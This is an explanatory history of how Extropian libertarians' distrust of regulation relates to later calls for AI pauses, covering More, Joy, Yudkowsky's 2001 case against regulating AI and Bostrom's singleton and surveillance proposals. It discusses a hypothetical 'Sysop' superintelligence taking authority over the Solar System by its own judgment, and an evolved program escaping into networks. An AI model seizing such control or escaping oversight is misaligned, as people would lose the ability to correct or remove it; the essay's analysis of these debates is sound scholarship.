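# From techno-libertarian distrust of regulation to AI safety calls for pauses and treaties

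## What the Extropians believed about government

Extropianism was a philosophy that combined optimism about technology with distrust of coercive government. Max More, a British philosopher living in California, set it out around 1990. It was a branch of transhumanism, the belief that people should use science to overcome the biological limits of human life, including ageing and death. Extropians were among the first to debate at length what would happen if machines became more intelligent than humans, and several people who helped start today's concern about dangerous AI took part in those debates. Since 2023, some of them, along with many people who were never Extropians, have asked governments to halt parts of AI development, control computing hardware and sign a treaty that states would uphold by force if necessary.

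Extropianism was one form of techno-libertarianism, the view that technology and markets should develop with little or no state control. Libertarians use "statism" as a critical term for the opposite disposition, reliance on government power to solve social problems. Max More applied the term to socialists in 1991, and some former allies now apply it to AI safety advocates.

A movement's politics can reverse because its members change their minds or because different people join. Only some of the people in this history started with Extropian beliefs, and much of today's AI safety field has no Extropian past. The Extropy Institute, which More and a friend founded to promote the philosophy, closed in 2006. Prominent advocates of caution such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to the subject from university research on neural networks.

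More and his friend Tom W. Bell, who wrote under the name T.O. Morrow, published the first issue of the journal *Extropy* in 1988. *The Extropian Creed* (2000), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, puts the print run at fifty copies. They used the word "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, as a metaphor for growth in intelligence, order and vitality. The email list began in August 1991, and the first conference followed in 1994. Newcomers could read the list free for thirty days and then had to pay an annual fee, which Goertzel thought was admirably consistent with their principles.

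The economist Robin Hanson wrote there, as did Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, who later worked together at Oxford on risks to human survival. Another contributor, Hal Finney, was also a cypherpunk, one of a group of programmers who wanted to keep encryption free from state control. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, with the novelist Vernor Vinge. The participants included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would become the best-known advocate of halting AI.

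Goertzel wrote that the vast majority of Extropians were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. James Hughes's *The Politics of Transhumanism* gives much the same account of the young, well-educated American men who made up most of the Extropian mailing list.

### Spontaneous order

The theory behind the Extropians' politics came largely from the economist F.A. Hayek. More (1991), in *Order Without Orderers*, defined spontaneous orders as orders that no one designs, though someone may have created the conditions for them. His examples were languages, crystals, biological species and free markets. He contrasted them with constructed orders such as a car, a painting or a computer program. Econlib, an online library of economics, describes spontaneous order in society as "an unintended order of intentional action".

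More first explained how a spontaneous order can arise. Its elements follow rules, and if the rules have the right structure, a pattern forms that nobody chose. In a market the rules are property rights, which More derived from self-ownership. In his view, the system needs force only against theft, assault, fraud and similar violations. The complexity of a constructed order is limited by what its designers can comprehend, but a spontaneous order avoids this limit because no single mind has to understand all of it.

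He also argued that a planner who wanted to replace the market would have to gather what billions of people know about their own work and wants. Some would refuse to share it. Others would be unable to, because much of a producer's skill is tacit: she cannot put it into words and may not know she has it. Official statistics need revision after publication, and by then the economy has changed. More added that planners would fail to coordinate all this information "no matter how powerful their data processing capacities". Prices make the task unnecessary, because what a producer charges reflects her tacit knowledge, and her customers can act on the price without knowing how she works.

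Max More extended this reasoning from goods to the alteration of human beings. He wanted individuals to experiment on themselves with drugs, implants and genetic changes, provided only that they did not interfere with anyone else's development. He argued that people who took different paths would make discoveries that a single plan would miss, and that exchange would spread the results.

Max More believed errors would come to light without a supervisor. He expected hypertext, then a novelty, to bring refutations to readers sooner. He also praised Hanson's proposal for betting markets on scientific questions, where people with ill-informed opinions would lose money.

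More wanted to abolish the laws that govern experiments with transformative technologies, and to begin with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that licenses medicines. He blamed the FDA's restrictions for many thousands of premature deaths a year. He thought a state that could not plan industrial investment would do no better at planning the future of the species. International institutions, in his view, should exist to restrain coercion between countries and to foster free trade and movement. He told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that research on complexity pointed to "a system without people in the middle".

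He granted in the essay, however, that planned orders have their place, and he left open whether property rights need a state to enforce them. Bell (1991) took up the anarchist side of that question in *Privately Produced Law*, published in the same issue.

The reasoning is strongest when the person who runs an experiment also bears the result. For harm to bystanders, More proposed extending property rights to deal with pollution and relying chiefly on restitution for theft or assault. Both remedies require that someone survives to make a claim. The essay also used AI as an example of spontaneous order. Brains and artificial neural networks organize themselves, and More expected market-style bidding among software agents to help coordinate a future machine mind.

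### Is the state a spontaneous order?

In July 1996 More posted the then-current version of the *Extropian Principles*, the movement's short statement of its values, to the list. One of the five principles was "Spontaneous Order". Two days later Goertzel (1996) asked why the state did not count as a spontaneous order. He wrote that it had emerged like thought patterns in a neural network, without anyone imposing it from outside. He also thought that free markets drift into monopoly, as software had under Microsoft, and he wanted some overall structure that would keep both governments and corporations from becoming repressive.

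Tim Freeman (1996) replied that spontaneous ordering tends toward good results when things repeatedly reorganize and compete. He argued that states last too long for this to happen, and that the United States hardly has to compete for Americans because most have never seriously compared it with another country as a place to live. Goertzel (1996) thought Freeman was calling a social pattern good because many starting points lead to it. He objected that a bad pattern can also persist, as a delusion does in an individual mind, so anyone who wanted to praise spontaneous orders would need a separate standard of goodness. Even Hanson (1996), an economist, said he had trouble understanding why the idea was central.

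In August, More (1996) responded to Finney's (1996) remark that everything that happens without a miracle, including government, is in some sense spontaneous. He replied that governments may result from a kind of spontaneous order without being examples of it, though he doubted even this. A market's rules are property rights and prices, but he could not say what rules had governed the brutality, accidents and false beliefs that produced powerful governments.

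Another member, Sarah Marr, suspected More of defining "spontaneous order" by what Extropians liked. More (1996) denied this, saying that whether an order is desirable has no bearing on whether it is spontaneous. In a further reply, More (1996) offered the corporation as a parallel, since it is a deliberately designed structure produced by a market that nobody designed.

Peter McCluskey (1996) disputed the claim about rules. He argued that ants organize a colony with false beliefs or none, and that nobody expects clear and simple rules behind the evolution of wings. He applied the same reasoning to the FDA, the agency More most disliked. Newspapers report deaths from bad drugs more prominently than deaths from the lack of good ones, so if congressmen merely react to the headlines, the FDA can develop without anyone having planned it.

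McCluskey had the stronger argument. More's own essay had counted biological evolution among the spontaneous orders, and evolution depends on accidents. More could still distinguish a process from its products. But once he had removed desirability from the definition, calling the market spontaneous gave no reason to prefer it to the state. That preference had to rest on rights or on evidence about results.

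Within days More (1996) announced that he would drop the principle, which he had been considering for more than a year. He wrote that most people could not readily understand the phrase "spontaneous order" and that it might suggest Extropians liked all such orders and their results. He planned to replace it with "Self-Ownership", which would have based the case on rights.

### From "Spontaneous Order" to "Open Society"

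The principle had already changed its name once. Finney reread list messages from about 1991 and found that "Spontaneous Order" had earlier been "Cooperative Diversity". He thought the two names expressed a similar idea. "Spontaneous Order" was in use by version 2.01, dated 7 August 1992, which the Lifeboat Foundation has republished in part. The name remained through version 2.6 of January 1996. "Self-Ownership" never became a principle. In October 1998, More (1998) told the list that the nearly final version 3.0 had "Open Society" instead.

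The content changed along with the label. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) had listed democracy with tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism as systems that humanity was leaving behind as it moved toward a society of autonomous agents whose plans the market would coordinate. He had also condemned environmentalists for "irresponsible doomsday predictions". In *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, More (1998) cut both passages. He now favored the rule of law, wanted legislators and enforcers to live under the same rules as everyone else, and described law and government as means to happiness and progress, to be kept or changed depending on how well they served an open society.

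One sentence of More's creed barely changed between 1996 and 1998. In 1996 he had "no use for the technocratic idea of central control by self-proclaimed experts"; in 1998 he inserted the word "coercive" before "central". In both years his reason was that no group of experts can understand and control anything as complex as a society. The revised creed was therefore compatible with general laws that bind everyone alike, but much harder to reconcile with a panel of specialists who decide which technologies others may build.

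Some members disliked the milder tone. Elaine Walker (2000), who had memorized parts of the old version and used to chant them, complained that the new one sounded "politically correct" and lacked grit.

Extropians disagreed about whether their creed had ever required libertarianism. In October 1997 Bostrom told the list that Extropianism included the view that something like anarcho-capitalism, a market society without a state, is a good thing. More (1997) objected that libertarianism had never been a defining idea of the Principles, and Bostrom (1997) withdrew the statement and apologized. More's claim fits the version of the Principles he published a year later. It is hard to reconcile with the 1996 version, in which he wrote that the free market embodied one of the five principles and regretted that it did not yet exist in a pure form.

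Members often opposed the state more strongly than the creed did. Greg Burch (1996), who wrote about law for the movement, reported that many Extropians thought private legal codes could more or less completely replace the coercive state. Finney (1997) pointed out that private law need not produce a libertarian society, because if people buy the laws they live under, a freedom that most of their neighbors despise may be prohibitively expensive.

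### Goertzel's criticism

When he wrote *The Extropian Creed* in September 2000, Goertzel had known the movement for several years and liked much of it. He shared the Extropians' anger at governments that stop people from experimenting on their own minds and bodies. But he wanted people to oppose "with great vigor" the alliance of transhuman technology with a libertarianism that he found simplistic and uncompassionate. He held that technological optimism does not logically require libertarian politics. He had once suggested to the Extropians' list that compassion is an ethical universal and that human dealings are not all economic. A few members flamed him, others sent refutations in the style of the novelist Ayn Rand, and the conversation moved on.

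Goertzel's evidence that the Extropians lacked compassion was partly anecdotal. The roboticist Hans Moravec, a hero of the movement, told an interviewer in 1993 that the social effects of robots were largely irrelevant because humanity would fall away like the spent stage of a rocket. Sasha Chislenko, a friend of Goertzel's who had fled the Soviet Union, once said, half joking, that people who could not pay for air should suffocate. Goertzel conceded that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, that Chislenko was unfailingly generous in person and that Max More imagined benevolent superhumans. A fairer criticism is that Extropians claimed unhindered technology would benefit everyone but wrote little about how the gains would reach the poor.

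Goertzel also described the young Yudkowsky, who wanted to write a program that could improve its own code and then leave the other problems of the future to it. Yudkowsky traced his libertarianism partly to his childhood, when his loving parents tried to direct his life and failed because they lacked understanding. He concluded that government fails its citizens in the same way, and fails worst at the frontier of technology. He published his own case against regulating AI the following year.

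### The Proactionary Principle

In 2004, More stated his objection to regulators in its most general form when he proposed the Proactionary Principle. He was arguing against the precautionary principle, which European Union law had adopted in the 1990s. Under that principle, authorities facing a threat of serious harm should act before scientists have fully established cause and effect. Stronger versions require innovators to prove that their products are safe.

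More reversed that burden of proof. He argued that because the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity, anyone who wants to restrict it must justify the restriction. They should judge the risk by the available science rather than public alarm, weigh the benefits lost as well as the harms prevented, and keep the restriction in proportion to the probability and size of the danger. This reasoning applies most clearly to his old complaint about the FDA, since delaying a good drug protects no one and the patients who die waiting for it seldom make the news.

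The principle does not forbid regulation. Someone who accepts More's demand for proportion could still favor severe controls if they thought advanced AI had a substantial chance of killing everyone. More opposes such controls, as would anyone who thinks the chance is remote and that controls would mean forgoing many cures. The burden of proof is harder to accept for someone who thinks the risk is substantial. Evidence about a drug accumulates patient by patient, and a regulator can withdraw the drug, but if a machine could overpower its makers, there might be no conclusive evidence of the danger until disaster struck.

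## The 2001 case against regulating or banning AI

In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky already believed that a badly designed AI could kill everyone, but he opposed both regulating and banning AI. He gave his reasons that year in *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length paper for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit where he was a research fellow. "Friendly AI" was his name for a superhuman AI designed to be reliably good for humans. In the policy chapter, he put minus signs next to regulation and "relinquishment", the proposal that humanity give up certain dangerous technologies, and a plus sign next to "selective support", which meant helping a preferred technology arrive first.

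### Joy's proposal and More's reply

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, proposed relinquishment. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in Wired, Joy (2000) warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could drive humans to extinction. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030.

Joy argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, while the new technologies required mainly knowledge. A small group could therefore cause mass destruction, and what it released might copy itself. He considered defensive shields but thought them as dangerous as the technologies they would guard against. He did not expect the courts to help either. In a footnote, he cited David Forrest's argument that no developer of nanotechnology could ever cover the cost of destroying the biosphere. That left only government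 regulation, which Joy called "not a comforting thought".

Joy's precedents came from arms control. The United States had given up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and treaties of 1972 and 1993 had banned biological and chemical weapons. Joy admitted that inspection would be harder for technologies that companies were developing for profit. It would require work on an unprecedented scale and some loss of privacy and commercial secrecy. He wrote much less about how to compel a country that refused, though he recalled the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The United Nations never adopted the plan, and Joy repeated the historian Richard Rhodes's suggestion that it failed because of its provision for sanctions.

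Max More answered within weeks. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (More, 2000) called relinquishment both unworkable and unethical. More argued that six billion people would not agree to forgo technologies that offered them great benefits and military power, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. If responsible countries alone held back, they would disarm themselves and leave the most powerful tools to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and to work on defenses. He accepted voluntary precautions, such as Eric Drexler's idea of nanomachines that stop working without a rare ingredient, but wrote that coercive enforcement would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia".

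The ethical objection was that delay would harm people. More called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity" and blamed Joy for ignoring the billions of people whom new medicine might save. He added that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the right choice, because he found mere survival inadequate without the free pursuit of knowledge and progress. Yudkowsky shared More's doubts about whether relinquishment could work, but he judged policies by whether they reduced the danger to humanity, so new facts could change his answer in a way that no discovery about AI could settle a disagreement over whether survival is enough.

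### Why Yudkowsky opposed regulation

Yudkowsky expected a committee, or Congress, to enforce whatever rules its members found most plausible, and he thought those rules would be wrong. Nearly all the proposals he had heard were for an "unbreakable" or "nontamperable" restraint, like the laws robots must obey in Isaac Asimov's stories. He objected that people who design such restraints imagine a mind that wants to break free. He thought an AI that could rewrite itself would be safe only if it wanted to be, and that once it stopped wanting to be safe, "you've already lost". He feared that legislators would see an AI's ability to rewrite itself, which his own design depended on, as a loophole.

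He preferred to rely on competition among researchers. He thought the most advanced projects would attract the brightest people, who would be the most likely to solve the problem of Friendliness. He thought a review board could do some good if it was wiser than the least competent of the leading projects, but it would impose its ideas on all the others. He did not want the state to adopt even his own theory, because he expected to improve it and thought progress would slow if researchers had to compete for political influence.

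This trust in the leading researchers depended on computing power being scarce, as Yudkowsky partly acknowledged. He thought only a genius could hope to build an AI on the computers of 2001, but that less talented people could do it as computers improved, until eventually "any good hacker" might succeed. He also expected Friendliness to take no more than a tenth of the effort that went into the rest of an AI, so a careful project would hardly fall behind. If safety takes a lot of effort, a developer loses ground by working on it when others don't, and a rule that binds them all becomes more attractive.

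Yudkowsky's objection about enforcement has held up better. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, recommended that self-copying nanomachines encrypt their blueprints, and an inspector can check whether they do. But Yudkowsky saw no way to check whether an AI's programmers had deceived themselves about their own motives while teaching it. He compared a law requiring Friendliness to one requiring modular code, which is built from separable parts. Programmers who didn't understand modularity, he argued, would write code that only looked modular. He concluded that no law could both be objectively verifiable in court and guarantee a Friendly AI. He preferred informal pressure from people who were free to judge each project for themselves. His argument is strong against certifying AIs as safe but weaker against a ban, because an inspector searching for a forbidden machine does not need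 to know whether it is Friendly.

Only one of Yudkowsky's objections was openly political. He wrote that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" works badly as a social process, because it fails as soon as someone else makes the same claim. Earlier, More had complained in similar terms about self-proclaimed experts. Yudkowsky's other objections concerned competence and enforcement, and someone with no libertarian sympathies could accept them. Still, in an April 2001 email to the journalist Declan McCullagh, he forecast a good chance that government would "interfere and mess up the Singularity".

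### Why he thought a ban would fail

Yudkowsky distinguished between keeping a technology rare and preventing anyone from inventing it. A public backlash might keep human cloning secretive and expensive, which could be enough to satisfy its opponents, but a ban on AI would fail if a single project anywhere succeeded.

Joy had imagined what might follow "if we could agree, as a species". Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed, and that a humanity united enough to forgo AI could more easily end world hunger. He thought that, at best, the United States and most other nations might ban AI. Computing power would meanwhile keep doubling about every two years, a trend known as Moore's Law, bringing AI within reach of noncompliant nations, then factions, then a lone hacker in a basement. Eventually someone might create it by accident. He suggested that anyone who claimed to be able to halt Moore's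 Law first abolish nuclear weapons as a test, since they have few or no civilian uses.

He also thought a failed ban would drive projects into hiding, prevent academics from spreading the theory of Friendliness, and give the lead to groups that cared less about safety. Faster computers would make AI easier to build but not make Friendliness easier to understand. An AI built later could also pass more quickly from human to superhuman ability. For these reasons, he wanted Friendly AI to arrive soon after computers became powerful enough to run it.

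By this reasoning, delay is harmful only if safety research gains little from the extra time. Yudkowsky held that inventing a theory of Friendliness would take the same intelligence however fast computers became, but equally intelligent researchers can get further in twenty years than in five. A law that banned building AI but allowed safety research would avoid much of the harm he predicted. He also took the growth of computing power as given, which he and other advocates of a halt no longer do.

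"Selective support" meant choosing a technology one likes and trying to accelerate it. Its advantage over a law was that each new supporter helped at once, whereas campaigners for a ban achieved nothing until they had enough power to pass it. The Singularity Institute planned to build a Friendly AI itself and urged other projects to adopt Friendliness. In April 2001 it had no code and was asking for money to start writing it. In October Yudkowsky told the Extropians' list that a research project might need serious funding and serious people but did not need the majority of a country's population.

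He particularly wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, because a Friendly AI could help people control nanotechnology, while safe nanotechnology would do less to make AI safe. The strategy was also risky, because people the institute convinced that superhuman AI was possible might try to build it without accepting the theory of Friendliness.

### Leitl's plea and the risk calculation

Eugen Leitl, a regular on the Extropian list, disagreed with those who wanted to go faster. He wrote that AI was a "monumentally bad idea" even if disaster was not certain, because the chance of it was too large to neglect. He asked whether the enthusiasts also let their children play Russian roulette. Leitl thought Joy was right and that people should "hold the horses until we're ready".

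Yudkowsky replied on 30 April 2001 that every course carried some existential risk, Nick Bostrom's term for a threat that could destroy humanity or permanently curtail its potential. The sensible aim was to make the total as small as possible. He illustrated this with a choice between two policies. Relinquishment has a 1% chance of removing the risk entirely and a 99% chance of producing a 60% risk, because rogue groups develop the technology in secret. Going ahead carries a certain 20% risk. The total risk under relinquishment is then

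0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594, or 59.4%.

That is almost three times the risk of going ahead. He used a similar example in *Creating Friendly AI*, comparing a 95% chance of a 90% risk, or 85.5% overall, with the same certain 20% risk.

Yudkowsky offered these numbers as illustrations, not estimates. Attempting a ban is safer than going ahead when (1 − *p*) × *f* is less than *g*, where *p* is the chance that the ban succeeds, *f* is the risk after a failed attempt and *g* is the risk of going ahead. The table changes one of his numbers at a time.

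| Change to the example | Risk if people attempt a ban | Risk if they go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 20% |
| The ban has a 50% chance of success | 30% | 20% |
| The ban has a 70% chance of success | 18% | 20% |
| A failed ban leaves the risk at 20% | 19.8% | 20% |
| Going ahead carries a 70% risk | 59.4% | 70% |

The ban would need better than a two-in-three chance of success to become the safer choice, so the result depends less on the 1% than on the assumptions that a failed ban triples the danger and that going ahead is fairly safe. Someone who thinks that nobody knows how to build a Friendly AI will put the risk of going ahead far above 20%, as Yudkowsky later did. Even a ban that will probably fail can then be worth attempting, provided that failure does not increase the danger further.

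Yudkowsky attributed Joy's position to an emotional intolerance of risk that made a 20% danger and a 60% danger both look like total disaster. Joy's essay suggests a simpler explanation, which is that he would have rejected the figure of 1% because he thought verification was difficult but possible and pointed to existing treaties.

Leitl had asked whether waiting was too much to ask. Yudkowsky said it was, unless Leitl could explain why slowing down would reduce the risk in as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it would increase it. The writer Damien Broderick asked how anyone would know when humanity was ready. Leitl answered the next day that being ready meant being less vulnerable. He argued that hardware was improving faster than programmers could learn to use it, which left a growing amount of computing power idle. Someone might use artificial evolution to breed a program that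 could exploit this idle power. If the program escaped into the network, people might die as a side effect of its growth.

Leitl hoped that humans would keep pace with AI by "uploading", or running a copy of a person's brain on a computer. He expected uploading to take longer to develop than AI, so he wanted time. He conceded that the plan was "iffy", because the first people to upload might not wait for the others. When Anders Sandberg pointed out that he was assuming a sudden jump in software ability, Leitl admitted it.

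Yudkowsky and Leitl both thought that hardware would improve faster than people's understanding of how to use it safely. Yudkowsky concluded that a careful project should succeed early, and Leitl that everyone should hold back. The weakness of Leitl's position was that he did not say who would enforce this. In June 2002 he proposed slowing the most dangerous experiments, but Ames (2002) called the idea "totally impractical", pointing to the millions of computers around the world. Yudkowsky eventually used words close to Leitl's about his own project. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled realizing that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready."

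### The Sysop

Although Yudkowsky distrusted governments, he thought a single AI would probably end up with authority over the whole Solar System. He called this AI the "Sysop", after the system operator who runs a computer. It would be a Friendly superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and it would control matter much as an operating system controls a computer. People could do as they liked with whatever they owned, but their property would stop responding if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbor's house. This arrangement is an example of what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top.

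Yudkowsky reached this prediction by considering the alternative, in which many independent AIs each run their own society. He compared creating each new AI to turning over a card. Most cards might be harmless, but eventually one would be an aggressor and destroy everyone who lacked a perfect defense. If perfect defenses existed, an evil society could torture its members behind them, and nobody outside could intervene.

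The rules he imagined for life under the Sysop were close to libertarian. Each of the six billion people alive would own an equal share of the Solar System, and anyone who preferred an unaltered life could stay on Earth. Anyone who created a new citizen would have to give that citizen enough computing power to live on, so that people could not copy themselves into poverty.

Some Extropians still objected. Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, complained that even if he built his own computing matter with his own nanobots, he would have to obey the Sysop's rules about its use. He would rather live free at the risk of destruction than safe in a cage. In a response that Jim Fehlinger quoted on the list, Yudkowsky challenged objectors to name one concrete thing that a person should be able to do but that the Sysop would forbid. Justin Corwin suggested running a game theory experiment on simulated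 minds of roughly human intelligence and then deleting them. Yudkowsky asked how Corwin would like to discover that he was such a simulation himself. A libertarian can accept that answer, since murder violates rights, but someone must then decide which programs count as people, and nobody could overrule the Sysop's decision.

Fehlinger worried that the Sysop might go wrong over a very long time and asked whether its subjects could leave. Yudkowsky replied that nobody would program it to rule. He said a Friendly AI would take on the role only if it judged this best for people, and would give it up if the arrangement failed. He also said people could escape in a catastrophe where the alternative was extinction. He could hardly have offered a general right to leave, because people who left could set up societies that practiced torture, which he wanted the Sysop to prevent.

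In August 2001 Sandberg called the Sysop an enlightened despot and objected to it much as More objected to economic planners. To learn what everybody wanted, the AI would have to process about as much information as the rest of society combined. It would then have to either limit society's growth or keep growing too, and most of society's resources would go into monitoring. Sandberg preferred a decentralized future in which disasters sometimes happen and people develop countermeasures. He considered both the Sysop and Joy's relinquishment too simple as solutions.

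Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute answered that the Sysop would resemble the United States Constitution, which prevents certain acts without limiting what people build on top of it. This answers part of the objection, since a ruler can forbid murder without knowing everyone's preferences. But the Sysop would also have to recognize a dangerous invention before anyone used it, and Sandberg doubted that any finite computer could always do so. Atkins asked in turn what would protect people if one disaster could kill them all, and Sandberg's reliance on countermeasures does not answer that question.

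By then the institute had removed nearly all references to the Sysop from its website. In December Yudkowsky described it as "a *prediction*, not a *decision*", and said the first Friendly AI would be free to reject it. During the argument that month he lost patience and told the list to consider the scenario "junked". At least one listener had taken the Sysop as a plan. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) describes, from memory more than two decades later, a talk to five people at which Yudkowsky proposed building one.

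The Sysop would have protected libertarian rights, and a believer in a minimal state might have welcomed its rules. But the Extropian principles that Goertzel quoted favored "decentralization of power", and the Sysop would have held all power without most of humanity having agreed to its creation. Yudkowsky could accept this because he objected to human rulers but not to central power in principle. He thought that humans abuse power for evolutionary reasons that would not apply to a well-designed AI. To ask states to halt AI, as he later did, he had to trust human rulers more or fear AI more than he had in 2001.

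## World order and surveillance in Oxford writing on existential risk

Like Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom contributed to the Extropians' list and imagined a power above all states. Bostrom, who later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, developed a more general version of the idea and published it in academic journals. In 2019 he argued that some future invention might force humanity to choose between catastrophe and a combination of constant surveillance and strong global governance. He did not recommend building either the surveillance or the governance, but he gave readers far outside the Extropian circle a reason to take global control seriously, several years before campaigners proposed a treaty to halt AI.

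### The singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) set two conditions for the single agency at the top of a singleton. It must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it must control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. The definition does not specify who holds this power or how they use it.

A world government is the most familiar example of a singleton. A democratic world republic would qualify only if no independent space colony or alien civilization lay within reach of Earth. A dictator who ruled the whole world would also head a singleton, but a dictator of one country does not, because other countries can still threaten him. Yudkowsky's Sysop would have been a singleton run by a machine.

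Bostrom also described a singleton with no ruler. In his example, a moral code tells people to favor others who follow it. Once enough people adopt the code and can detect those who break it, everyone else has a selfish reason to join. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate the whole world, the result is a singleton.

He warned against assuming that every singleton would have the faults of a large bureaucracy. A superintelligent machine might guarantee only security and a few other minimal functions of government, and people might hardly notice it in daily life. A libertarian could accept almost all of this, except that nobody could ever overthrow the machine.

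All singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone ends up worse off because nobody can bind all the parties. Bostrom's first example was arms races. He took another from Robin Hanson, who had modeled the colonization of space in 1998 and predicted that, without a singleton, competing colonists would burn up resources they might have shared.

Bostrom acknowledged that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilization. When a single state adopts a disastrous economic system today, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and its reformers can point to more successful countries. A singleton would have no rivals, so these corrections would disappear. Tim Freeman had made a similar argument on the Extropians' list, that good orders come from repeated competition.

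Bostrom nevertheless thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. His historical evidence was that people have organized themselves on a growing scale, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international alliances. This is weak support for the final step to a singleton, since empires also break up and the world has far more independent states than it had in 1945. He also argued that whoever gained a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could stop others from catching up. With good enough surveillance and mind control, the resulting order might last forever.

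### The urn of inventions

Bostrom argued for stronger control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in *Global Policy* in 2019. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom attributed the absence of a black ball so far to luck rather than wise policy.

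Bostrom illustrated the danger by imagining a different history of physics. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom supposed instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without spreading the secret to some of them. If the government had closed the physics departments, idle students would have worked out why. Sooner or later someone would have destroyed a city, out of hatred, for extortion or to see what would happen.

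The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this story. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom called the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is the present one,

- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law;
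- no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake; and
- people and governments have varied motives, so that many pursue their own interests and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defined "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share. The threshold is still far below extinction. This affects how much people should be willing to sacrifice to prevent devastation, because humanity could recover from losing 15% of its members, but perhaps not from a government it can never remove.

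Bostrom sorted the possible disasters by their causes. In one category, "easy nukes", destruction becomes easy enough for the few people who want it to achieve it. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, would destroy a city regardless of the penalty.

In "safe first strike", the danger comes from governments with ordinary motives. During the Cold War, each superpower hid missiles in submarines, so neither could hope to disarm the other by attacking first. Had submarines been easy to track, fear alone might have driven one side to strike. Bostrom put a race to build superintelligence in the same category. The leading developer might have to launch its AI before making it safe, or else lose the lead to someone who would take greater risks.

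In "worse global warming," disaster could come from ordinary people rather than a powerful villain or a nervous general. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the world might warm by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius, although each driver and factory owner would contribute almost nothing. Finally, people might destroy themselves by mistake. American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test in 1954 to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. In 1942, Manhattan Project scientists had considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom thought it lucky that the mistake was in the calculation of the bomb's yield and not in the earlier one about the atmosphere.

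These stories show that the laws of physics could have made technology more dangerous, but not how likely the next invention is to be a black ball. Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thought nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

### Surveillance and global governance

Bill Joy had proposed giving up certain technologies. Bostrom thought giving up technological development altogether was unrealistic and the resulting stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he favored slowing dangerous technologies and accelerating protective ones, so that defenses would be ready before the weapons. This resembles the "selective support" that Yudkowsky advocated in 2001, though Bostrom also wanted to hold some research back. If no adequate defense exists, however, this approach only delays the danger.

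Bostrom also expected little from making people less destructive. He estimated that halving the number of people willing to cause a disaster might reduce the risk by 5% or 10%. A simple calculation gives similar figures. Suppose nobody knows whether a disaster would require one willing person, a thousand or a million, and the threshold is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of the range. Halving the number of willing people covers about 0.3 of a step, since log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3. The chance of disaster therefore falls by about ten percentage points if the range covers three steps, and by about five if it covers six.

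Bostrom concluded that a general defense would need much more effective policing within states and much stronger global governance. To show what the policing might involve, he imagined a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose guards could watch any inmate. In it, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only in places with enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts, and software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how a government might use the tag.

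Bostrom wrote that if the cost of surveillance fell to about $140 per person a year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1% of its GDP. Monitoring the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about $1.1 trillion at that rate. That is less than 1% of world output when adjusted for lower prices in poor countries, but slightly more than 1% at market exchange rates. Bostrom thought the savings on crime, courts and prisons might exceed the cost.

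National surveillance would not prevent a war between states, or protect other countries if one state refused to watch its citizens. Bostrom therefore wanted an authority that could forbid governments to use a black-ball technology and inspect them as intrusively as necessary. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, he wrote, a country that rejected surveillance because of its constitutional right to privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community". He compared such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, whereas an Extropian would have considered it the only free country left.

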